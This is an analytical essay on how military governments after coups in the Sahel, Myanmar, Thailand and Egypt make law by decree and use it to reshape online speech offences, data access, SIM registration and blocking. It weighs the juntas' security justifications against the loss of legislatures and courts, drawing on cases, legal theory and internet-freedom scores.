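# How governments that rule by decree after coups change digital surveillance and speech law

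## How coup governments make law by decree

A coup d'état is a seizure of state power, usually by soldiers, outside the procedure that the constitution lays down. A coup government, or junta, is the group of officers who hold power afterwards, or the body they create to hold it. Juntas seldom try to rule without law, because they need rules that police, ministries, banks and phone companies will follow. They have usually closed the parliament, so they write those rules themselves. In the general sense, a decree is any binding rule that the executive makes alone.

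Soldiers took power in Egypt in July 2013, in Thailand in May 2014, in Mali in August 2020 and again in May 2021, in Myanmar in February 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger and Gabon in the summer of 2023. Most of these governments went on to change the law on online speech, telecoms or personal data, and people who study them disagree about why. The rulers cite war, terrorism and disinformation. Critics blame the absence of parliaments and courts. Others think that existing equipment, the money to buy more and the laws left by elected governments explain more than the coup does. Judging between these explanations requires understanding how a junta's decree comes to count as law.

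### What a coup does to the law

Coup governments first suspend the constitution or give another text precedence over it. *Le statut constitutionnel des auteurs de coups d'Etat, présidents de transition* (Bidouzo, 2025), a study of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, treats suspension as the natural extension of the coup. Niger's officers seized power on 26 July 2023 and suspended the 2010 constitution by ordinance two days later. Unlike a repealed constitution, a suspended one remains formally valid but has no effect, so the officers can restore whichever parts suit them. Other juntas keep the constitution in force but place another text above it. Mali's transition charter of September 2020 and Burkina Faso's of October 2022 both prevailed over the constitution wherever the two conflicted. Mali reversed its clause after the junta put a new constitution to a referendum in 2023, and the constitution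 now prevails. A country whose rulers have suspended the constitution, or can override it without legal consequence, is a non-constitutional state.

Next the rulers dissolve parliament and claim its power to legislate, for themselves or for an assembly they appoint, but they keep the rest of the law. After Niger's 2010 coup, the junta's ordinance left existing laws and regulations in force unless the junta expressly repealed them, and it left officials in their posts, according to the text that ConstitutionNet (2023) reproduces. Guinea's officers did the same for national laws and treaties in an ordinance issued twelve days after their coup of September 2021, and a ministerial order on fisheries in République de Guinée (2023) still lists that ordinance among its legal grounds. This matters a great deal for surveillance, because a junta inherits the existing cybercrime acts, telecom licences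 and phone-registration rules and can change them a clause at a time.

### Routes to the power to legislate

In countries that took their public law from France, the constitution divides lawmaking by subject between parliament and the executive. Crimes, penalties and civil liberties need a statute, and the executive regulates most other subjects by ordinary decree. An ordinance is a decree on a matter that normally needs a statute. Elected governments issue ordinances too, but parliament must first pass an enabling law that sets the subjects and the time period, and it later votes on whether to keep the ordinances, a step called ratification.

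Under the Refoundation Charter of March 2025, Niger's interim constitution, only the president, General Abdourahamane Tiani, may legislate, and he does so by ordinance (EU SEE, *Enabling Environment Baseline Snapshot*, 2026). A Consultative Council for Refoundation acts in place of the dissolved parliament for five years (Sakr, *Niger installs transitional council in accordance with interim constitutional charter*, 2025). The regions chose some of its 194 members and the authorities named others directly (Benin Web TV, *Niger*). The council gives only opinions and recommendations, so no law depends on its vote. The substantive work on laws happens in cabinet. On 26 December 2025 the Council of Ministers, chaired by Tiani, adopted a draft ordinance on general mobilisation that obliges citizens, among other things, not to exchange information that might impede mobilisation (MFWA, *Niger draft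 mobilisation ordinance raises rights concerns*).

Mali and Burkina Faso kept something closer to a legislature. The transition president appoints the 147 members of Mali's National Transition Council by decree, under *Loi n°2025-029 du 08 juillet 2025 portant révision de la Charte* (Journal officiel de la République du Mali, 2025). The council passes enabling laws and ratifies ordinances, so Mali still formally follows the French sequence. A law of July 2023 authorised the government to issue ordinances, and in August the government used one to approve a development-bank loan (Journal officiel de la République du Mali, 2023). Earlier that year, the council passed a single-article law ratifying an ordinance that had changed the status of judges four months before, in December 2022 (République du Mali, 2023).

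*Restoring Constitutional Order After Coups* (Noël, 2026) finds that Mali's 2023 constitution keeps broad ordinance-making powers for a president whom parliament can hardly remove, so this power will outlast the transition. Burkina Faso's rulers have made only limited amendments to the 1991 constitution, and their charter created an appointed Transitional Legislative Assembly. Gabon's junta began by creating its own ruling committee in an ordinance of 31 August 2023, the day after its coup. Within weeks it had installed the presiding officers of a two-chamber transitional parliament, before naming the members (Direct Infos Gabon, 2023). Appointed assemblies can amend bills, and their debates may leave a record that cabinet meetings do not, but it is unclear whether members appointed by decree can reject one.

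Myanmar's generals said they had followed the 2008 constitution, which an earlier junta drafted. It lets the president declare a nationwide emergency. Section 418 then has him transfer legislative, executive and judicial power to the commander-in-chief, and section 419 lets the commander-in-chief use those powers himself or through a body that includes him. On 1 February 2021 soldiers detained the elected president, Win Myint, and a military-nominated vice-president signed the declaration as acting president. The generals' legal case depends on that signature, since Win Myint had neither resigned nor died. The commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, formed the State Administration Council (SAC) the next day, and it legislated until the emergency ended in July 2025. By April 2026 Myanmar again had a president and two houses with speakers, as Eleven Myanmar's *Myanmar establishes new National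 Defence and Security Council* (2026) shows, and Min Aung Hlaing was the president.

Thailand's junta, the National Council for Peace and Order (NCPO), made law for two months before it had any written basis to do so. From 22 May 2014, it issued numbered announcements, which mostly set general rules, and numbered orders, many of which applied to particular people, such as those summoned to report to the army. Announcement 37, issued three days after the coup, gave military courts jurisdiction over civilians accused of offences against the monarchy or national security.

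Thailand's interim charter took effect on 22 July 2014. GISWatch's *The criminalisation of freedom of expression online* (2017), a chapter by the Thai legal group iLaw, describes three of its sections. Section 44 let the junta's leader, General Prayuth Chan-o-cha, bypass parliament and the courts to issue any order he thought necessary for reform, unity or security. Section 47 declared the junta's announcements and orders "lawful, constitutional, and final". Section 48 gave junta members immunity. Prayuth had used section 44 at least 160 times by 2017, while an appointed assembly passed ordinary acts. Section 279 of the 2017 constitution continued to protect his orders.

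Egypt's army suspended the constitution on 3 July 2013 and made Adly Mansour, the head of the Supreme Constitutional Court, interim president. Five days later Mansour issued a constitutional declaration that let him legislate, after consulting the cabinet, until a new house took office. Laws made this way are decree-laws, the Egyptian term for presidential decrees that have the force of a statute and are issued while parliament is not sitting. No parliament sat until January 2016, when it had fifteen days under article 156 of the new constitution to review the decree-laws.

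### A telecom decision in Niamey

On 8 January 2026, the council of Niger's telecom regulator, ARCEP (2026), staggered the deadlines for mobile operators to adopt uniform text messages for balance checks, bundle purchases, bonuses and the end of a call. Three operators had reported technical difficulties, and the new deadlines ran to the end of March. Following French practice, the decision opens with a list of the legal texts it is based on, each line beginning with *Vu* ("having regard to").

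The list begins with the Refoundation Charter and the ordinance that suspended the constitution. Next are two statutes of July 2018, passed by an elected parliament, one regulating electronic communications and the other creating the regulator. The junta amended the statute on the regulator by ordinance in February 2024. An ordinance had already amended the statute on communications in January 2022, when Niger had an elected president, Mohamed Bazoum, and a working parliament. The list also includes a 2018 tariff decree and the junta's decrees appointing the regulator's director-general in November 2023, the president of its council in September 2024 and the council's members in April 2025.

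Civilian governments also issue ordinances, so a count used to measure military rule in Niger would have to exclude Bazoum's. The coup removed the parliament that used to authorize ordinances beforehand and ratify them afterward. It left most of the telecom code alone but changed who applies it. The list also gives some idea of why companies comply. The operators asked for more time to meet the regulator's demands over billing messages, but did not dispute its authority. Demands for subscriber data can reach the same legal departments through the same regulator, under the same statutes.

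### Why courts accept coup law

An operator that wanted to refuse such a demand would need a court willing to rule it unlawful, and in Niger it has few options. The junta abolished the Constitutional Court. Under République du Niger's *Ordonnance n° 2024-11 du 11 avril 2024* (2024), a single State Court does the work of the two former top courts, and Tiani appoints its judges by decree. The State Court can annul an administrative decision for excess of power, which would cover a ruling by the regulator, but its listed powers do not include reviewing whether an ordinance complies with the charter.

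Courts elsewhere kept their powers and still upheld coup law. The best-known justification comes from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who held that a coup is, in legal terms, a revolution because it changes the constitution by means the constitution does not prescribe. In his theory, every legal order rests on the assumption that people ought to obey its first constitution, and jurists make that assumption only about orders that people generally obey. If people generally obey the new rulers, a new legal order has replaced the old one.

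In October 1958, Pakistan's Supreme Court relied on Hans Kelsen's legal theory to hold in *State v Dosso* that a successful coup is a lawful way of changing a constitution. A council of tribal elders had convicted Dosso under a colonial frontier regulation, and the High Court had ruled for him because the 1956 constitution guaranteed equality before the law. President Iskander Mirza then abrogated the constitution, so the Supreme Court held that the guarantee no longer applied and ruled against Dosso. The army chief, Ayub Khan, deposed Mirza that same month. The court overruled *Dosso* in *Asma Jilani* in 1972, reasoning that Kelsen had described how jurists recognise a legal order but had not instructed judges to uphold one. By then, Yahya Khan, the military ruler whose acts were at issue, had already lost power.

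Necessity is a narrower ground. A judge who relies on it can hold that the coup was illegal and still enforce the measures that keep the state running, for as long as the emergency lasts. The same Pakistani court used it in 1977 to uphold General Zia-ul-Haq's takeover, but kept the power to review his acts. In 1981 Zia removed that power and required judges to take a new oath. The doctrine can limit a coup government only while there are judges in office who are able to apply it.

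Courts in francophone Africa often give thinner reasoning. Article 167 of Burkina Faso's constitution declares any power that comes from a coup illegal. In 2022 the Constitutional Council nevertheless held that the founding act of the junta that took power that January was a provisional norm of constitutional value, and that the constitution's article on filling a vacant presidency could not apply because it conflicted with that act. Bidouzo objects that the judges were testing the constitution against the junta's text. He also accepts that they had to end a legal vacuum for which the constitution provides no procedure. This is an argument from necessity, but it sets no limit on what the junta may do next.

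Thailand's Supreme Court has tied the power to make law more directly to control of the state. In 1953 it held that the group behind the 1947 coup could make and repeal laws because it had succeeded in taking power. In 1962 it held that the commands of the leader of the 1958 coup were law, although no parliament had approved them and the king had not enacted them. The court did not rely on Kelsen's theory, and its reasoning put no time limit on such laws. Some announcements from the juntas of 1958 and 1971 stayed in force for decades.

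### Four kinds of digital rule

Most digital rules that juntas make, or inherit and tighten, concern speech offences, access to data, identity registration, or powers to block or shut down networks.

A speech offence is a crime committed by saying or posting something. Typical charges are defamation and "disturbing public order", and the vaguer the wording, the more the outcome depends on who prosecutes and who judges. According to GISWatch, a Thai military court sentenced a tour agent named Pongsak to 60 years for six Facebook posts, halved to 30 because he pleaded guilty. He was charged under the penal code's section on insulting the monarchy and the Computer Crimes Act. Both laws predated the coup, but the junta introduced the use of a military court to try the case.

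The state gets access to data in two main ways, lawful interception and data retention. In lawful interception, the law obliges an operator to give the state access to calls, messages or traffic. Typically an official sends the operator a phone number or account, with a warrant where the law requires one, and the operator's equipment copies the target's traffic as it passes and forwards the copy to a monitoring centre. In some countries the agencies have a permanent connection of their own, and the operator never learns whom they are watching. Interception can capture content (what people said) and metadata (who contacted whom, when and from which phone mast). Interception begins only when the order arrives. To give the state access to earlier records, data retention laws oblige companies to store user records for a fixed time. Since nobody knows in advance whose records will matter, companies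 have to store everyone's records.

Identity registration ties a phone number (the SIM card) or a handset's serial number (the IMEI) to a named person, increasingly through a national register of fingerprints or faces. In April 2026, Niger's cabinet took up the creation of an agency under the interior ministry to run biometric registration nationwide, according to the Conseil des Ministres' *Conclusion Conseil des Ministres du mercredi 22 avril 2026* (2026). The cabinet acted by ordinary decree under a 2020 statute on public bodies.

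Blocking usually starts when an authority sends operators a list of sites. An operator can make its servers return no address for those sites, or use deep packet inspection equipment, which examines internet traffic as it passes and can identify, record or block it. The same equipment can recognise many virtual private networks (VPNs), which encrypt a connection and route it through another computer, often to reach blocked sites. Shutdowns are cruder, with operators switching off mobile data or all services in a district or a whole country. The legal basis for blocking or a shutdown is often a public-order clause in the telecom act or the operator's licence, and an operator that refuses risks losing its licence.

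These kinds of rules depend on one another. The authorities may use a stored log to find the phone number that posted a message, the SIM register to find the name attached to it, and a speech offence to bring a charge. But some rules need a more formal legal step to change than others. In systems on the French model, new crimes belong to the domain of statute, so a junta has to issue an ordinance or go through its assembly, and the text normally appears in the official gazette. Changing a registration deadline or a list of sites to block may need only a minister's order or a regulator's decision under an existing act, so a junta can change a good deal without a new ordinance.

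## The governments' case for the decrees

Ministers and army spokesmen in coup governments give four main reasons for their digital rules. They say that fighting an armed insurgency requires speed and secrecy, that false reports get people killed and damage soldiers' morale, that police need powers against online fraud that older laws lack, and that foreign platforms and broadcasters reach the public without answering to national law. The threats are real, and elected governments use versions of all four arguments, so any assessment of the decrees depends heavily on whether their texts match the stated reasons.

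### Secrecy and speed in wartime

Mali's rulers can point to a war that grew worse in 2026. On 25 April JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate in the Sahel, and the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a northern separatist group, attacked Bamako, Kati, Gao and Kidal together, killing the defence minister, General Sadio Camara. RFI's *Mali : les jihadistes et les indépendantistes reprennent l'offensive* describes new attacks by the two groups in July, from north to south. On 10 September jihadists killed at least 50 Malian soldiers and five Russian paramilitaries at a camp in Dioura, according to security sources cited in allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Nine days later they attacked a post on the edge of the capital. At the end of November allAfrica reported a blockade of Tonka, a town near Timbuktu, where traders could not hold the Sunday market. The conflict monitor ACLED counted 3,435 deaths from militant attacks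 in the first seven months of 2026, up from 2,546 in the same months of 2024, according to ABC News' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026).

JNIM has also severely restricted fuel imports since 2025, so the army escorts tankers to Bamako. On 11 July, 901 tankers arrived in one convoy, according to the army's figures in Alwihda Info's *Mali : la DIRPA dresse un bilan musclé des opérations* (2026). Anyone who posts the route of such a convoy while it is on the road helps the people who want to burn it, and the post does harm because it is accurate. This is the best argument for secrecy, but it supports only brief secrecy, since the army itself announced the convoy's route and size a month later.

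Niger's draft ordinance on general mobilisation applies the same reasoning far more widely. MFWA reports that it restricts what citizens may share and requires them to inform the authorities about nationals of "hostile" countries. The government justified it as necessary to protect the territory, the population and the state's vital interests against growing threats, according to TRT World's *Niger approves nationwide mobilisation to address rising security threats*. MFWA accepts that a state must defend its territory, but asks for clear definitions, proportionate measures and independent oversight.

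The argument that decrees are faster is weaker. Mali's cabinet adopted a bill on 25 June 2026 that replaced the country's 2004 defence law and brought cyberdefence into national security. The appointed assembly passed it on 9 July (*Mali : le Conseil national de Transition adopte une nouvelle loi*, 2026). An elected parliament might have taken longer than two weeks, but not necessarily much longer. After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukraine's elected parliament took a month to make it a crime to publish the locations of troops and weapons without authorisation.

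Critics also point to worsening security under military rule. Soldiers took power in Mali in 2020 citing the security crisis, and analysts told ABC News that armed groups had since spread further than they did under civilian governments. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of speech rules, and the war might have gone worse without them, but it weakens the broader promise that officers would fight more effectively without civilian procedure.

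### False reports

Colonel-major Bakary Bocar Maïga, the Malian army's information chief, told reporters in August 2026 that "fake news" was a weapon of mass destruction against social cohesion. He said manipulated posts on social media were meant to demoralise troops and sow doubt among the public. Where militias and jihadists both recruit along ethnic lines, a false report of a massacre could provoke real killings before it is corrected.

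Fakes have also become easier to make. JNIM, networks that favour the FLA and Russian-linked outlets all use AI for propaganda in Mali, according to *Mali : JNIM, FLA, Russie… l'IA ouvre une nouvelle guerre de l'information* (2026). The Russian-linked outlets complicate the official account, because Russian paramilitaries fight on the government's side. Burkina Faso's government is also active online. In August 2026 its communication minister, Pingdwendé Gilbert Ouédraogo, publicly praised the BIR-C, a group that acts for the government on social networks. Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, had accused the government of setting up a "digital militia" against the press, according to RFI's *Burkina Faso*.

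Niger's officials have given the fullest legal reasoning. An elected government abolished prison terms for online defamation and insult in 2022, and General Tiani restored them by ordinance in June 2024. The justice minister, Alio Daouda, argued that the 2022 reform had gone against the wishes of most Nigeriens and had produced a "proliferation" of insults and of data likely to disturb public order, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Niger reinstates prison sentences for journalists for defamation, insult* (2024). An opinion poll or a count of complaints could check these claims.

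Critics answer that officials use these rules against reporting that embarrasses them. According to the Committee to Protect Journalists, Niger's police arrested the newspaper editor Ali Soumana after the prime minister complained about an article on cigarette customs fraud, and a judge charged him with defamation and with spreading data likely to disturb public order. The article did not concern the war. In January 2025 Niger's communication minister suspended the channel Canal 3 TV for 30 days after its editor-in-chief commented on ministers' performance, but lifted the suspension three days later, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Niger* (2026).

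Some restrictions do concern the war, and the governments' case for these is harder to dismiss. In April 2024 Human Rights Watch reported that Burkinabe soldiers had killed at least 223 villagers in two attacks on one day in February. The media regulator told internet providers to block for two weeks the sites of the BBC and Voice of America, which had covered the report. It called their coverage disinformation likely to discredit the army, as Channels Television reported. The communications minister dismissed the findings as baseless and announced the same weekend that the killings had led to a judicial inquiry, according to *Burkina Faso suspends more international news media*. The government therefore rejected the report before its own inquiry had established whether it was true.

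Restrictions of this kind also leave the public more dependent on the army's figures. Maïga announced that soldiers had escorted 15,589 tankers in June and July, 7,717 loaded and 8,172 empty. Those two numbers add up to 15,889, and the difference is probably a slip. The army's claim to have neutralised 1,850 terrorists in the same two months matters far more, and outsiders can hardly check it.

### Fraud and scam compounds

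The most detailed official defence of a cybercrime law comes from Egypt, where the parliament elected in 2015 passed one in 2018. Mohamed Hegazy, who headed the communications ministry's legislation committee, said in *Q&A* (El-Gundy 2018), an interview for the state-owned site Ahram Online, that Egypt had until then lacked offences covering online identity theft, card theft or hacking. The law also obliges internet providers to keep user logs for 180 days. Hegazy defended this requirement on the grounds that investigators need a court order, which takes time to get. This is a sensible argument for some retention, because a court order is useless if the provider has already deleted the records. Critics object to another clause of the same article, which requires providers to give security agencies the technical help they request, even without a court order.

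The Myanmar junta's Cybersecurity Law, in force since July 2025, lists the effective investigation of cybercrime among its aims, according to The Star's *Myanmar enforces Cybersecurity Law, targeting unauthorised online gambling and VPN services* (2025). The UN human rights office estimated in 2023 that criminal groups might be holding at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and forcing them to run online scams, often from guarded compounds near the Thai border. In October 2025 state media announced that the army had raided one of the best-known compounds, KK Park, and detained more than 2,000 people.

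The junta probably did not lack legal powers, though. Myanmar's penal code already covered cheating and kidnapping, and several of the compounds developed on land held by a Karen militia long allied with the army. The soldiers who entered KK Park seized 30 Starlink satellite terminals, which connect without a domestic phone company, so rules for local operators do little to stop their use. SpaceX, which runs Starlink, said that month that it had cut off more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam sites.

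### Foreign broadcasters and platforms

Officials argue that blocking is the only effective sanction against a broadcaster in Paris or Washington, which has much less to lose than a local station from a fine or the withdrawal of its licence. Burkina Faso suspended the French channel France 24 in March 2023 after it aired an interview with the head of al-Qaeda's North African branch. JURIST's *Burkina Faso suspends broadcasts from France 24 over Al Qaeda interview* (2023) reports that the communications minister at the time called the channel a "communications agency for these terrorists". In October 2024 the regulator suspended Voice of America (VOA) for three months for demoralising troops, and the authorities temporarily barred local stations from relaying international programmes, according to the Media Foundation for West Africa's *Burkina Faso suspends VOA, bans local relay of international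 programmes* (2024).

Niger's government also presents the issue as one of sovereignty. In a speech to the UN General Assembly, the Government of Niger (2025) accused France of arming and training terrorists and of running a disinformation campaign to discredit Niger's institutions and army. Mali cited public order and "baseless accusations" of abuses by Sahelian security forces when it banned the magazine *Jeune Afrique* in January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Mali's Junta Cracks Down on Freedom of Expression* (2026). Moussa Ngom of the Committee to Protect Journalists replied that the three Sahelian allies had become hostile to any journalism that might criticise their handling of security.

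Elected governments have acted on similar grounds. The European Union barred the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in March 2022, citing war propaganda. Australia's government announced in June 2026 that platforms failing to keep out children under 16 would face fines of up to 99 million Australian dollars (Burkina24, *Australie : Les amendes contre les réseaux sociaux vont presque doubler*, 2026). France's parliament voted a month later to close social networks to children under 15. In Côte d'Ivoire, the defence ministry threatened prosecutions over a false report that the minister's wife had died (Cheickna, *Fausse annonce du décès de l'épouse du ministre de la Défense*, 2026).

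The European ban is the closest parallel to the Sahelian ones, and press freedom groups criticised it too. But RT France could challenge it before the EU's General Court, which examined whether the ban was proportionate and upheld it in July 2022. The Australian and French rules concern children's accounts and put the duty on companies, so they lend less support to a decree that jails people for what they post.

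### How well the texts fit

Officials accept in principle that these rules need limits. Niger's justice ministry said the 2024 ordinance aimed to "strike a balance" between free expression, individual rights and public safety, according to JURIST's *Reporters Without Borders warns of growing press censorship and repression threat* (2024). A representative of Mali's communication ministry spoke of the same balance at a workshop in September 2026, as *Regulation du cyberespace* (2026) reports. Readers can check whether a rule strikes this balance by asking whether it defines the harm, requires the statement to be false, expires, and allows the person affected to go to court.

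France's 2018 law on the manipulation of information does well on all four counts, and Sahelian lawyers trained in French public law could easily adapt it. It applies during the three months before a national vote and covers inaccurate or misleading claims of fact that could distort the result, but only if someone is spreading them deliberately, on a large scale, and by artificial or automated means. A judge must rule within 48 hours, and the parties can appeal. The law is so narrow that it can fail the people who invoke it. In 2019 a Paris court refused to order the removal of a misleading tweet by the interior minister.

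A wartime version could punish anyone who knowingly publishes a false statement of fact that is likely to provoke violence. It would lapse unless the government publicly renewed it, and a judge would have to rule within days. Military secrets need a separate rule because the danger comes from true information. That rule can cover true statements only if it names what is secret, as Ukraine's does with the location and movement of forces, and only until the army publishes the information itself.

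Niger's public-order offence leaves the harm undefined, covers true information as well as false, and has no end date. In October 2025 a former presidential adviser posted an invitation to a government news conference about compulsory salary deductions to fund the fight against terrorism. The invitation was genuine and the government did announce the deductions, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists, but the authorities still detained journalists who had shared it. Reporters Without Borders counted seven journalists targeted under the law in two months (*In Niger, 7 journalists targeted by abusive use of cybercrime law*, 2025). The accused can defend themselves in court, but junta leader Tiani appoints the country's top judges, and in August 2025 the junta dissolved four justice-sector unions, as *Journalists in Niger Arrested Under Cybercrime Law* notes.

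The mobilisation draft is somewhat better limited in time, because its duties apply only once the government orders a mobilisation. But it forbids more than military information, so a complaint about requisitioned trucks could count as hindering the mobilisation.

Several of Burkina Faso's suspension orders have clear end dates, from two weeks to six months, though the 2023 order against France 24 had none. The orders give weaker grounds for treating the content as false. In June 2024 the regulator suspended the channel TV5 for six months over "tendentious remarks bordering on disinformation", as quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso Junta Again Suspends TV News Broadcasts* (2024), but a remark that borders on disinformation may well be true. Mali's ministry banned *Jeune Afrique* by its own decision for defamation and condoning terrorism, though a criminal court could have tried both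 accusations.

Egypt's law comes closest on procedure. According to Hegazy, prosecutors must bring a court evidence of a crime that the law lists and that threatens national security or the economy. The site's owner can appeal, and can try again three months after losing. In an emergency the authorities can have a site blocked first, but must then quickly seek a court's approval. This meets the governments' argument that they need to act fast, while keeping a judge involved. But more than 100 sites were already inaccessible in Egypt when Hegazy gave the interview, including the independent news outlet Mada Masr, and he said his ministry knew nothing about them. He also conceded that the law's offence of attacking "family values" was broader than the examples the drafters had in mind.

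Egypt and Myanmar both define offences most precisely for theft and hacking, where the harm is a loss of money or damage to a system, and most loosely for content. Myanmar, for example, bans distributing material "not suitable for public viewing". A government mainly worried about fraud could have enacted the theft and hacking offences without the content offences.

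## The case that the loss of legislatures and courts is decisive

Rights organisations attribute the loose wording of these texts to the absence of effective checks on the officers who wrote them. Amnesty International's *Advocacy note on human rights concerns in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger* (2026) describes military-appointed parliaments and the dissolution of political parties in Niger (March 2025), Mali (May 2025) and Burkina Faso (January 2026). Judges have also come under pressure. Over four days in August 2024, seven Burkinabe magistrates who had handled cases sensitive for the government received conscription notices. On this view, surveillance and speech law changes abruptly after a coup because the people who could have blocked the changes are gone. Many political scientists agree and have stated the argument precisely enough to test.

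### Veto players

A veto player is a person or body that must agree before a law can change. George Tsebelis built a general theory on the idea in *Veto Players* (2002). Suppose that rules on phone interception lie on a scale from 0, the present law, under which police need a judge's warrant for every number, to 10, under which any officer can listen at will. The president wants 10, and the majority in parliament wants 2. The majority will accept anything up to 4, which is as far from 2 as the present law is, so the president proposes 4. If a constitutional court must also agree and its judges want 1, they will accept nothing above 2. In general, a veto player with an ideal point *x* accepts rules up to 2*x*, and the lowest of these limits binds the president. If a coup closes both institutions, a ruler who wants 10 can decree it.

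The same model implies that a coup should make little difference when parliament would have accepted the president's preferred law anyway. A parliament whose majority prefers 6 accepts anything up to 12, so the president could have had 10 without a coup. The model also suggests why a junta's rules can outlast the junta. Once the law stands at 10, a new parliament that prefers 2 cannot lower it if a president or senate satisfied with 10 must also agree. The model does not imply that a coup will make the law more repressive, because a ruler without veto players who wanted stricter warrant requirements could adopt them immediately.

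Decrees alone do not prove that the veto players have gone. In *Executive Decree Authority* (1998), John Carey and Matthew Shugart treat decree authority as an executive's power to make law in place of the assembly. They ask whether a decree takes effect before the assembly acts, and whether it stays in force if the assembly never does. Elected legislatures often grant this power because bills stall or a matter is urgent, and doing so is fairly safe while they can repeal the decrees and refuse the next grant. Niger's ordinances now take effect and stay in force with no elected body able to repeal them or refuse the power to issue more. Mali's council still ratifies ordinances, but in the terms of the example, its appointed members probably want something close to 10.

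The effect of removing courts is easiest to see in Thailand, as described in the 2016 edition of *Thailand* by Freedom House, a US organisation that scores countries on political and online freedom. Under the Computer Crimes Act of 2007, ministry officials who wanted to block a page could ask a court for an order. After the coup of May 2014, the junta's announcement 17 and a later request from the telecom regulator let officials of any rank, and employees of internet providers, block pages on their own judgement. Official statistics on blocking stopped as a result. The courts had been a modest check, though, since earlier governments had blocked tens of thousands of sites and had also used emergency laws to censor in 2010.

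Closing the parliament did not remove every obstacle either. In June 2015 the Thai cabinet quietly ordered the ministry to route international traffic through a single gateway to control websites and news from abroad. An internet user found the order in September. Over 150,000 people signed a petition in less than two weeks, others overloaded government websites by reloading them, and a deputy prime minister announced that the plan had been halted.

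Juntas have also taken over regulators, which can block government decisions, though on a smaller scale than legislatures and courts. The International Press Institute's *The information frontline* reports that the head of state now appoints the president of Burkina Faso's media regulator, whom its members used to elect. In January 2026 the government merged the regulator with the data protection authority. Niger replaced its media council with a state-controlled body in September 2025, and the following May that body ordered the immediate shutdown of several outlets, including Agence France-Presse and *Jeune Afrique*. However, Niger's junta had already blocked RFI and France 24 soon after the 2023 coup, so the takeover gave a regular procedure to something the junta was already doing.

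### Why rulers with guns write laws

A difficulty for the whole argument is that if officers can simply order a blocking, it is not obvious why they would need a law or why anyone should care who votes on it. On the night of Myanmar's coup, force was enough to cut the internet. Armed soldiers walked into the offices of telecom companies and demanded a nationwide shutdown, according to Freedom House's *Myanmar*.

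Running a phone network for years takes the cooperation of thousands of people whom no soldier is watching. In December 2021 Myanmar's transport and communications ministry ordered every mobile operator to double its data prices, and it soon added a tax on SIM cards. Billing departments can apply such rules only if someone writes down the rate, the date and the customers covered. Thailand's junta also needed written rules, because companies seldom commit tens of billions of baht without them. After the winner of a mobile spectrum auction defaulted on its payment, General Prayuth used section 44, the clause that let him issue any order he chose, to set a new auction date in 2016 and a reserve price of 75.6 billion baht. His order also set how long the existing operator could keep serving its customers. That operator was the only bidder and paid the reserve price.

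In *Rule by Law* (2008), a collection on courts in authoritarian states, Tom Ginsburg and Tamir Moustafa list five ways such rulers use courts: to control opponents, claim legality, keep officials in line, reassure traders and investors, and shift blame for unpopular policies. Speech prosecutions mainly serve the first two. In October 2025 a Malian court sentenced a former prime minister, Moussa Mara, to a year in prison over a post on X about people detained for their opinions. The conviction gave the authorities a court ruling they could cite at home and abroad. Prosecution has not replaced methods such as abduction, which provide no such ruling. In May 2026 hooded men seized the Malian lawyer and politician Mountaga Tall at his home, according to Amnesty.

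Courts can also rule against the governments that use them, and Ginsburg and Moustafa describe how regimes guard against this. Judges learn to avoid cases that matter to the regime, special courts take those cases instead, rules limit who may sue, and governments weaken the lawyers and associations that would bring a challenge. Thailand's military courts and Niger's dissolved justice unions are examples. In Chile, the Constitutional Court created under General Pinochet's own constitution ruled in 1985 that a proper electoral tribunal had to oversee the coming plebiscite on his rule, which he lost in 1988. The case supports the view that courts matter, but it also shows that a military government may leave in place a court that can rule against it.

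### Digital repression across countries

Cross-country research has mostly focused on what digital repression does for autocrats. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright studied 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year. The 37 that collapsed between 2000 and 2017 had significantly lower average levels of digital repression than the survivors. Autocracies that used more digital repression also faced a lower risk of protest, and those that increased it tended to torture and kill more opponents.

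Their measure of digital repression comes from V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg. V-Dem asks several experts on each country to rate, for example, how much the government filters the internet, shuts it down or monitors social media. A statistical model corrects for experts who grade more harshly than others. Steven Feldstein built an index from the same data for *The Rise of Digital Repression* (2021) and found that authoritarian governments use these tools far more than democracies.

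The survival result may run in the other direction, with survival producing the repression, because a government that is already secure has more years to buy equipment and train people to run it. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) handles this problem better by comparing Chinese counties that received digital surveillance systems at different times. After the systems arrived, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. China had no coup in those years, and its counties all answered to the same party leadership.

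These studies give good reason to think that rulers benefit from digital controls and so have a motive to expand them. They do not isolate the effect of losing a parliament or a court. The most useful evidence of that effect comes from comparing the same country before and after a coup.

### Scores before and after two coups

Freedom House's annual *Freedom on the Net* scores countries from 0 (least free) to 100 on 21 questions about access, limits on content and violations of users' rights. Each recent edition covers the year ending 31 May. Freedom House reversed the scale in 2019, but higher scores in the table always mean more freedom.

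| Country | Edition | Score | Who governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 2013 | 40 | Elected government |
| Thailand | 2016 | 34 | NCPO |
| Thailand | 2019 | 35 | NCPO, near its end |
| Thailand | 2022 | 39 | Elected lower house, senate appointed by the junta |
| Thailand | 2025 | 39 | Elected coalition that included military-aligned parties |
| Myanmar | 2014 | 40 | Civilian government led by former generals |
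| Myanmar | 2020 | 31 | Elected government, with the army holding a quarter of the seats in parliament |
| Myanmar | 2021 | 17 | SAC from February |
| Myanmar | 2022 | 12 | SAC |
| Myanmar | 2023 | 10 | SAC |
| Myanmar | 2024 | 9 | SAC |
| Myanmar | 2026 | 9 | SAC until July 2025, then its successors |

Myanmar is the strongest evidence for this view. Its internet freedom score fell from 31 to 17 in Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2021* (2021), the most severe decline the project had ever documented, and that edition covered only the first four months of junta rule. The score dropped to 12 in Freedom House's *Myanmar* (2022) and to 10 a year later, according to DVB's *Myanmar's online freedom second worst globally*. In 2026 it was 9 for the third year running, level with China and Iran, according to the Burmese-language outlet KIC News (2026). But the score had already fallen nine points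 under a sitting parliament, from a peak of 40 in 2014 (The Diplomat, 2024).

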